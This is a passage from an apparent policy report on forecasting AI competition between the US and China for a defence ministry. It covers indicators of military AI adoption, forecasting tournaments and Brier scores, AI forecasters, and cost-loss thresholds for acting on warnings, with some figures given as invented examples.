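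Evidence on American forces is easier to get but has the same gaps. CSET judged in 2021 that Chinese military spending on AI was roughly equal to American spending. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?* reports that the US Army requested $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget and plans to put them in every formation from infantry squads upwards. A budget request does not show that squads have the drones or are trained to use them. *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 study by Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco of CSET, examines why AI decision tools have not spread further among military staffs and finds that access to data is critical. A better model will not help staffs much if they lack that access.

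CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, many of whom feared that the PLA lagged the US military in fielding AI. Probasco and colleagues warn Americans that leading in AI models does not guarantee leading in deployment. Each side knows its own delays firsthand but judges its rival by its plans, so both may overestimate the other.

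### From tenders to combat

The ministry wants to know whether Chinese units will use AI decision aids routinely within two years or will still be experimenting. Its planners estimate how likely they would be to see each kind of evidence in each case. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if routine / if experimenting | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New tenders for AI tools | 0.95 / 0.90 | 1.1 |
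| A parade or speech featuring AI | 0.90 / 0.80 | 1.1 |
| A budget for maintaining the tools | 0.50 / 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Doctrine that assigns staff duties around them | 0.50 / 0.20 | 2.5 |
| A repeat order for the same tool | 0.60 / 0.20 | 3 |
| A standard training course for ordinary officers | 0.45 / 0.15 | 3 |
| A permanent unit to run and repair them | 0.40 / 0.10 | 4 |
| An unscripted exercise in which staffs rely on them | 0.30 / 0.05 | 6 |
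| Use in combat, with losses replaced | 0.02 / 0.002 | 10 |

The most common evidence of military adoption is nearly worthless, and the best evidence, which comes from combat, is rare. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so combat provides no evidence about its forces yet. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, instead drew partly on accounts from American, Indian, Japanese, Taiwanese and other personnel who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. People who have had these encounters can notice whether a crew copes when something goes wrong, which analysts could not learn from a procurement tender.

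Russian forces are the opposite case. Much of their planning is secret, but they have been fighting in Ukraine since 2022 against an enemy that collects their wreckage. Analysts could watch Russian units adopt small attack drones and, in 2024, begin guiding some of them through long fibre-optic cables that jammers cannot affect. This cheap and important adaptation did not require AI, so a ministry that had waited for a Russian announcement about AI would have missed it.

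### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones were a civilian technology, and much of what later made them important in Ukraine was visible before Russia's 2022 invasion. Hobby quadcopters with good cameras were on sale by the mid-2010s. Ukrainian volunteers adapted commercial drones for reconnaissance after Russia first attacked in 2014. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters used quadcopters to drop grenades on Iraqi troops. Hobbyists were already racing the kind of fast, camera-guided drones that soldiers later flew into vehicles.

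Defence planners saw these developments, but many drew other lessons from them. In 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using drones made by the Chinese company DJI because it feared its data was not secure. When Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 2020, commentators focused on larger military drones. Few expected two industrial armies to use up cheap quadcopters almost like ammunition.

Procurement notices would have been a poor indicator of drone adoption in Ukraine, because soldiers and volunteers bought many of the first drones, often with donations. Replacement rates would have been a better indicator, because an army that keeps replacing drones after the enemy has learned to jam them and shoot them down must find them useful. RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

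Suppose an analyst in early 2016 had given a 10 percent chance that cheap commercial drones would become a main weapon of a large war within ten years. Armed groups improvise with many kinds of weapons, so the grenades at Mosul were perhaps only twice as likely if that change was coming as if it was not. They raise the forecast to 18 percent. Heavy and repeated replacement by a regular army might be six times as likely if the change was coming, even given what happened at Mosul, and raises the forecast to 57 percent. That evidence appeared only during the war, early enough to help other armies but probably too late for Ukraine and Russia. These ratios also partly reflect hindsight, because nobody has counted the improvised weapons that never became important.

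The case also complicates the argument that adoption is slow, because Ukraine went from scattered volunteer teams to a separate branch for unmanned systems in about two years of full-scale war. The US Army, which was at peace and could watch, made its large request for small drones more than three years after the invasion. The US Navy had likewise needed the First World War to complete its shift to radio. A ministry that measures a rival's adoption in peacetime should expect adoption to speed up sharply if fighting starts, particularly where the technology is cheap and soldiers can buy it themselves.

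For AI, the closest parallel is an open-weight model that a soldier downloads onto a laptop. The ministry adds two things to its watch list: instructions soldiers share for using such models, and units that keep paying for the same tool out of their own funds.

### Announcements and mirror-imaging

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* recounts that Beijing's September 2025 parade centred on ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft. The parade showed that China could build examples, but not how many it had, whether they worked under jamming or who could repair them. Written sources can also make it unclear how far adoption has gone. A US Army paper, T2COM (2025), says that the PLA intends to become a fully "intelligentized" force, meaning one built around AI and similar technologies, by 2035. When such a statement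 is passed on to a minister, "intends to" can easily become "will". The ministry's planners now label each reported system as wanted, ordered, tested, issued or used, and require separate evidence to move it up a stage.

Mirror-imaging is assuming that a rival will think and act as one's own side would. An American officer might expect AI to help junior commanders make their own decisions, because American forces value initiative. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants decision aids partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. In the PLA, the same software could therefore tighten central control. An opponent that had prepared to fight many quick local commanders would then face an army that acts on one plan and may struggle when its networks fail.

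Official Chinese statements do not settle which it will be. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that the PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but doubts that the promise can be kept. The newspaper is written for officers whose jobs are at stake, so it would probably print similar reassurance either way.

To correct for mirror-imaging, the planners start from the weaknesses the PLA sees in itself and what it fears in its enemy. Its concern about weak officers suggests it will want centralised decision aids, and its fear of American submarines and satellites suggests it will want the sensing tools that fill its procurement requests. The planners then write down an indicator that would distinguish an army that centralises decisions from one that delegates them: whether battalion commanders in a Chinese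 exercise keep using AI to make their own decisions when the network is cut, or stop and wait for orders.

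## Forecasting the signposts and keeping score

The ministry now has signposts for AI capability, chips and power, and military adoption. Planners can get warning before a signpost occurs by asking forecasters how probable it is and watching how their answers change. They can then score the forecasts against events to learn how far to trust the forecasters.

### From scenarios to clusters of questions

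Scenarios describe whole futures without saying how likely they are, and forecasts give probabilities for events so narrow that a minister may not see why they matter. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose connecting the two with question clusters, which are sets of short-term questions whose answers together indicate which scenario is emerging. The questions have to be short-term because even the best forecasters' accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

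Scoblic and Tetlock use four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding", as their example. The cluster of forecasting questions for a triumphant China includes whether it would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when Chinese state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. They say that one rising forecast should not settle the argument, but that the United States might reconsider its strategy if the whole cluster rose.

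Taiwan kept the island, and China's official growth rate for 2023 was about 5 percent. Planners can infer little about 2050 from either result, because Taiwan losing the island and China growing faster were both unlikely even if China was on its way to dominance. A cluster made up only of dramatic events will have probabilities near zero in every scenario, so planners should include some events that are fairly likely in one scenario and much less likely in another.

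Each question must also pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will China catch up in AI?" is too vague to pass. The planners could instead ask "On 30 June 2027, will Epoch AI's index show a Chinese model scoring at least as high as the best American model did on 28 February?", which passes if they also say what happens when Epoch revises its scores. Small differences in wording can change forecasts a great deal. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

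Writing such questions by hand is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves them automatically. A ministry would still need to choose among them. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* summarises the method of Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, who keep the questions with the highest value of information and revise the scenarios when an answer contradicts a key assumption.

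The ministry's planners still see a 40 percent chance of the scenario in which catching up is easy, and they write a cluster for it. All the figures are invented.

| Event by 30 June 2027 | Probability if easy / if hard | January forecast | March forecast | Implied chance in March that catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model matches the American frontier within four months | 0.60 / 0.15 | 33% | 42% | 60% |
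| Two independent estimates show that a strong Chinese model needed a tenth of the usual compute | 0.50 / 0.10 | 26% | 32% | 55% |
| A Chinese model solves half the tasks on a private hacking test | 0.40 / 0.10 | 22% | 25% | 50% |

The last column works backward from each event's forecast to the probability *p* that catching up is easy. The forecast for the first event should be 0.60*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.42 gives *p* = (0.42 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.60.

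None of the three events has happened by March, but the probability implied by their forecasts has risen from 40 percent to an average of 55 percent. The planners average the three figures because the same news may have moved them all. If only the first had risen, they would look for a cause specific to that event, such as a laboratory announcing an early release date. The method works badly for events that are almost as likely in one scenario as in the other. If an event had a probability of 0.90 in one scenario and 0.80 in the other, a one-point change in its forecast would move the implied probability by ten points.

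The planners give forecasters the questions without the scenarios, since reading a vivid story tends to raise people's estimates of whatever happens in it.

### CSET's trial

CSET tried a simplified version of this idea in 2020. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe Foretell, a pilot project with about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. The project started with three scenarios for 2025:

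- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions between the United States and China rise while the American AI industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions ease and the industry booms, with a remote, global workforce.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise, the industry declines, and AI companies rely more on defence money.

Page and colleagues broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each. For tensions, they used trade between the two countries, visas for highly accomplished Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. An algorithm projected each quantity from its past values, and the crowd made its own forecast.

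The "trend departure" is the gap between the crowd's forecast and the projection, divided by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval. For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. Dividing by the interval keeps a volatile quantity from looking more surprising than a steady one. The departures for the four measures of tension averaged 0.6.

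The crowd expected both tensions and Pentagon spending on AI research to exceed their trends, so Page and colleagues judged the two high-tension scenarios most likely. That conclusion depended on how they combined the results. The largest departure from trend by far was 5.2, for remote software jobs, and it favoured Virtually Integrated. A simple average across each scenario's predictors would have put Virtually Integrated first, at about 0.9, with Tense Economic-Security Balance at 0.3. Page and colleagues declined to average at that level because it would magnify errors. A likelihood ratio would have helped, because the pandemic was pushing up remote work whichever scenario was coming, so even a huge departure was weak evidence for any of them.

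CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* later scored 16 of the forecasts. The crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd did better on eight quantities, worse on three, and tied on five. For trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the projection was $635 billion, while the actual figure was $560 billion. But the crowd was wrong about the direction of one of the two predictors used to choose the scenarios. It expected Pentagon AI contracts and grants to be well above trend, and they came in below it.

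CSET warns that the sample was small and that some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting. The trial is encouraging evidence that a crowd can spot a break in a trend, but it did not score the scenarios themselves. By 2025 tensions were high and the American AI industry was booming, which best fits one of the three scenarios, Tense Economic-Security Balance, though a random guess would have been right a third of the time. Foretell became part of a larger government-support programme called INFER in January 2022.

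### Scoring the ministry's warnings

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA used in its forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, studied more than a million forecasts of over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the project's best forecasters scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information, though Tetlock recruited the team and has an interest in the comparison.

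For a yes-or-no question, the score is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so planners should check which version they are reading.

Here the ministry scores five of its own warnings and compares them with forecasts based only on how often similar events have happened before.

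| Warning | Ministry's forecast | Past frequency | Did it happen? | Ministry's score | Score using past frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model matches the frontier within four months | 0.40 | 0.30 | No | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Washington tightens chip controls | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| An ally grants a fifth more export licences | 0.30 | 0.20 | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The Chinese army reorders an AI tool | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
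| A leading Chinese laboratory stops publishing | 0.60 | 0.10 | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.15** | **0.11** |

The ministry's forecasts did better than a coin toss but worse than forecasts based only on past frequencies, mainly because of one confident warning about a laboratory. Five warnings are too few to judge a team. With more, the planners can also check calibration, or whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If only nine of 20 warnings at 70 percent come true, the minister should treat the team's "70 percent" as roughly 45 percent until its calibration improves.

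The Brier score discourages exaggeration. An analyst who believes an event is 30 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. If the analyst says 60 percent to get a minister's attention, the expected score worsens to 0.30.

The planners should score a forecast for every day it stands, because a correct warning on the last day is of little use. Suppose the team gives an event a 30 percent chance for 60 days and 90 percent for the next 30, and then it happens. The final forecast scores 0.01, but the average over all 90 days is 0.33. The team should also record any action the ministry took. Otherwise a warning that led the ministry to prevent the event would count as a mistake.

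Scoring is least helpful for rare disasters. If an event has a 1 percent chance each year, a forecaster who correctly says 1 percent will average a score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible will average 0.0100. It would take centuries of results to tell them apart. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments suit extreme risks poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The ministry can score its warnings about chips and models, but a good record on those does not prove that its estimate of the risk of war is sound.

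### The record on AI

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best model scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected about 52 percent in 2025, but the score reached 50.3 percent in 2022. One forecaster says in the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* that the 2022 result was above the top of their 90 percent range. The forecasting website limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains part of the overconfidence but probably not most of it.

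Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* compared forecasts from several groups. According to Sarma and colleagues, Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. AI researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters continued to guess too low. However, Steinhardt also found that forecasters had overestimated progress on robustness, a model's ability to keep working when someone tries to fool it.

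A larger tournament gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups guessed too low on AI, superforecasters by a wider margin.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

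| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
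| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

Todd's August 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's, but AI had beaten both by the end of the year. The error on revenue was much smaller, and most forecasters were right about the wider economy. The record is therefore stronger evidence that forecasters underestimate what AI can do than that they misjudge how soon it will transform everything else.

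### Correcting a known bias

How much a planner should correct a forecast about AI depends on who made it and what it was about. Other forecasts of the tests in that table were good, so planners should not simply double every forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. In contrast, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

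A correction for past errors should also use a suitable scale. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was 62 points too low, but adding 62 points to a forecast of 60 percent would give an impossible 122 percent. He says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Working in odds addresses both problems. In Epoch AI's survey, the FrontierMath score started at 2 percent and reached about 40 percent by the end of 2025, so the odds of solving a problem grew 33-fold. The same pace for nine more months would have given 90 percent by September 2026, close to the actual 94 percent.

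That calculation is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the starting point. Epoch AI also lists a score of 24 percent after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Starting from 24, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method gives 54 percent for September 2026. Sarma and colleagues add that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. A planner in December 2025 could reasonably have chosen either starting score, so the forecast should have been a wide range that included both 54 and 90 percent.

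A small record also justifies only a partial correction. Suppose the ministry's team has eight finished forecasts of when AI would reach particular scores, and on average AI took 60 percent of the expected time. A full correction would turn a new forecast of ten months into six. Statisticians often multiply such a correction by *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of independent cases and *k* is larger when the errors vary more. The eight forecasts were all made in the same year and missed the same acceleration, so they might count as only four independent cases. If *k* is also 4, the planners apply half the correction and forecast eight months. They also keep the original forecast, score both, and drop the correction if it starts to do worse than the original.

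This correction applies to how quickly AI improves, not to the gap between countries. If American and Chinese laboratories both move faster than expected, the gap in months may stay the same.

### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

Forecasters start from a description of what AI can do now, and that description quickly goes out of date. Sarma and colleagues' report from early 2026 gives the status of each of its indicators at the time, but several of those statuses are now out of date because of results from later that year.

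| Subject | Status in early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of reasoning | Well below expert level on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 | 94% on FrontierMath by September |
| Automated AI research | AI raises productivity, but people direct strategy and think of new hypotheses | METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI |
| Operations such as hacking | Limited ability to carry out complex tasks alone | The best models usually complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert 20 hours |
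| Economic effects | Not yet visible in national statistics | Still no large effect on output or employment by October |

One entry was arguably out of date when the report was published, since a 20 February snapshot elsewhere in the report puts Google's best model at about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The economic entry has held up well. The ministry should therefore date every status entry and check those about capability monthly, while a yearly check may be enough for the economy.

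Frequent checking also gives forecasters faster feedback. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI. They caution that someone who is good at these questions may still be poor at vaguer, longer-term ones.

### AI as a forecaster

In April 2025, it looked too early for a ministry to hand AI the job of updating hundreds of questions. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a study by the American think tank SCSP and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They saw promise in using AI to track more indicators of conflict and to list possible outcomes quickly after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services neglect.

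The technology has improved a great deal since then. AI forecasters are usually frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found superforecasters still modestly ahead on ForecastBench, a continuing test on real events. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

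That comparison relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that stopped in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in this dispute because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Competitions in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time avoid this problem. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August. He had doubted AI forecasters a year earlier, though he now works with a company that makes one.

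*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises an objection that matters more to a ministry. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants see the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. None of the 527 entrants, human or AI, reliably beat that price. The ministry's questions about chip deliveries or Chinese staff exercises will mostly have no market, so the AI would have to forecast without a price to consult.

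AI forecasters also seem weakest on two kinds of question the ministry cares about. The first is conditional questions, such as how the gap would change if an ally relaxed its export controls. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think it trails top superforecasters on them. The second is questions about AI's own capabilities, which both AI systems and leading human forecasters continue to underestimate. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. Adding an AI forecaster to a human team may therefore reinforce the team's tendency to underestimate AI.

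Surprise attacks are harder to forecast. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that major geopolitical events are rare, that researchers have recorded past conflicts inconsistently, and that much depends on individuals' decisions. No amount of data on Tunisia would have shown that a particular fruit seller would set himself on fire and start the Arab Spring. A system can learn from thousands of elections and price movements, but from very few wars between great powers.

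Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because adversaries can use their own AI systems to feed it false information. Secrecy rules and legal limits will also prevent it from using some of the relevant data.

The ministry uses AI to update forecasts on its many routine questions every day, while people forecast the conditional questions and those about AI progress. It scores each kind of question separately. It runs the system on its own computers because a list of its questions would show an outsider what it fears. When a forecast jumps, an analyst runs it again without anything that Chinese companies or officials published. If the forecast falls from, say, 60 percent to 35, the warning depends heavily on evidence that China controls, and the analyst looks for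 another source before taking the warning to the minister.

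## Setting the level at which to act

A minister can't decide whether to act from a forecast of 40 percent alone, because that probability may justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. The ministry also has to weigh what acting would cost against what it would save. Weather forecasters have long had a simple rule for this.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs *C*, and that an event with probability *p* will cause a loss *L* if nobody acts. A ministry that acts pays *C* whatever happens. One that does nothing can expect to lose *pL* on average. It should therefore act when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

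*p* > *C* / *L*

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs it $600. The threshold is the ratio of the two, 0.1, so the boy should shout even if he thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers should put up with as many as nine false alarms in ten.

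If a hedge costs the ministry 2 billion and prevents a loss of 10 billion, the threshold is 2 / 10 = 0.20. Few hedges prevent the whole loss. If this one prevents half, it saves 5 billion, and the threshold rises to 2 / 5 = 0.40.

The cost should include side effects, such as an ally relaxing its export controls when it hears about the hedge. The loss should be an average over the whole scenario, including the cases in which Chinese laboratories catch up and no harm follows. The loss is usually harder to estimate than the cost. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 20, the threshold for the hedge that prevents half of it could range from 0.80 down to 0.20.

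An advocate of a hedge can therefore justify it by imagining a large enough disaster. Sarma and colleagues warn that the usual argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much can justify almost any spending if taken to extremes. The harm from overreacting is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research that a premature rule discouraged. The ministry has someone other than the hedge's advocate estimate the loss.

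### Cheap and reversible steps first

The ministry's planners list three steps against the scenario in which catching up is easy, and the ministry can take one or two without taking all three. The figure for the loss each step prevents assumes that the ministry has already taken the steps listed above it.

| Step | Cost | Further loss prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| List exposed systems and draft the network-defence contracts | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
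| Take the most sensitive systems off the internet | 0.6 | 3 | 20% |
| Sign the contracts | 2 | 4 | 50% |

At the current forecast of 40 percent, the first two steps are worth taking and the third is not. If a Chinese model matched the frontier within four months, the forecast would rise to 73 percent and the ministry should sign.

The threshold for a step is also lower if the step can be reversed. Suppose the contracts had a break clause that returned 1.5 of the 2 if the threat did not appear. Signing would then be worthwhile when 4*p* > 2 − 1.5(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 20 percent. Even if the supplier charged an extra 0.3 for the clause, the threshold would be only 32 percent, and the ministry could sign now. This assumes the ministry would learn in time that it could cancel. But the supplier refuses the ministry's request for a break clause, so the threshold stays at 50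 percent.

Some steps can be justified with almost no forecasting. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in September 2025 called these "no-regrets" actions, and their examples included contingency plans, war games and regular exchanges of information with AI companies. Sarma and colleagues also favour investments that pay off in every scenario, such as the expertise to test AI systems. These steps still take money and staff time, so "low-regrets" would be a more accurate name.

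### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a crippling attack on the ministry's networks has a 1 percent chance of happening in any month, and an alarm catches 90 percent of attacks but also sounds in 5 percent of quiet months. In 1,000 months there would be about 10 attacks, and the alarm would catch 9. It would also sound in about 50 of the 990 quiet months. Only 9 of its 59 or so warnings, about 15 percent, would be real.

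This is a good alarm by most standards. It raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 15, which is enough to justify a precaution with a threshold of 10 percent but not one with a threshold of 20. Catching every attack would increase the share of alarms that are real only to 17 percent, while halving the false alarms would increase it to 27. If a second alarm of the same quality also sounded, and the two really were independent, the chance of an attack would rise to 77 percent.

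Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that as an event becomes rarer, average losses depend more on the false alarm rate and less on how many events the system catches. But he notes that people may care more about avoiding a terrible outcome than about the average. In his example, a hazard strikes one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest when the system raises a false alarm on 8 percent of quiet days, but losses in an unusually bad month are lowest when it does so on 23 percent. A government that might not recover from one large loss has good reason to accept extra false alarms.

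Volcanoes provide a real example. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied eruption forecasts to past records from five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the paper estimates that closing the trails on each warning would have cut losses by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms. That figure comes from a single eruption and assumes officials would have acted on every warning.

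Their results for Whakaari in New Zealand show a problem with applying the rule mechanically. They assume that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions costs $20 million, so a missed eruption costs $4 million on average. The rule would put the threshold at about 0.13, but the forecasts were most valuable with a threshold of 0.85 to 0.90. One likely reason is that the model's scores were much higher than the true chance of an eruption. The ministry should therefore check its forecasters' calibration before comparing their figures with a threshold.

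### What false alarms do to trust

The cost-loss rule assumes that people will respond to the next alarm no matter how many earlier ones were false. Israeli commanders did not respond in October 1973, after General Elazar's warning in May had proved false.

About 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies disagree on whether false alarms make warnings less effective. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents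 took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

Deaths are a better measure than survey responses, although areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. A controlled experiment also supports a moderate cry-wolf effect. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes participants deciding whether to salt roads against ice. They trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 percent were.

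Ministers may be more sensitive to false alarms than the public because the same few people hear every alarm. Nautilus describes a similar situation in Carnation, a town below a dam, where a siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether it was real. In a four-year term, a minister with the network alarm described above would get two or three false warnings, and there is a 62 percent chance that no attack would happen. The minister could easily conclude that the alarm was useless.

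One response is to warn less often. In Roulston and Smith's model, people comply more when warnings are more reliable, so the best threshold for warning can be far above *C*/*L*. For a precaution that cost a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold was about 0.30 in the most favourable case, and using it instead of 0.01 cut expected costs by more than half. The gain was under 5 percent when events were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, because those users acted only on near-certain forecasts, which were rarely issued. Raising the threshold would therefore do little for a ministry worried about rare attacks.

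Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters give a probability and leave the decision to the user. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) adds that openness can help maintain trust. Before the first alarm, the planners therefore tell the minister that about 85 percent of the system's warnings will be false, and which precautions are worth taking anyway. The best time to do this is when the minister approves the system. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, an experiment by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, people buying warnings of an unlikely event did not fully allow for the cost of false alarms.

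*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large risks. They expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happens. An agreed trigger level protects analysts from some of that blame, because they only have to report that an indicator has reached it.

### Starting before the capability exists

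A trigger set at the right probability can still come too late. Suppose that American AI becomes able to shut down a well-defended military network without human help, and a rival matches it eight months later, about the gap that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If replacing the vulnerable software takes 18 months, the work must begin 10 months before the American capability appears to finish before the rival catches up.

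If the ministry waited for a demonstration, it would be exposed for ten months. It has to act on a forecast or an earlier sign, such as success on a simpler version of the task. The gap is also uncertain. If it could be 4 to 14 months, as Epoch AI found for past models, work would have to begin 14 months before the demonstration for the shortest gap and 4 months before for the longest. Drafting contracts and training staff early can shorten the 18 months, which is another reason to take inexpensive steps first.

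The ministry can start the work now or decide again in six months. If it starts now, it will be ready in 10 months. If it waits, it will be ready in 16 months at the earliest. The expected loss from waiting is therefore the chance that the capability first appears between months 10 and 16, multiplied by the loss from being unprepared when it does. If that chance is 15 percent and the loss is 10 units, the expected loss is 1.5 units.

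Waiting might also save money, because the news could let the ministry cancel a programme that costs 2. If there is an even chance of that, waiting saves 1 on average, which is too little to justify the risk, so the ministry should start now. It should wait only if the chance of the capability appearing between those months is below 10 percent. This calculation counts any period of exposure as the full loss, so it somewhat overstates the case for starting early.

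Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing security measures on AI's demonstrated capabilities, and help for displaced workers on observed effects on jobs. But they say benefits and retraining programmes may take years to set up, so governments should build them before unemployment rises.

### Should triggers be automatic?

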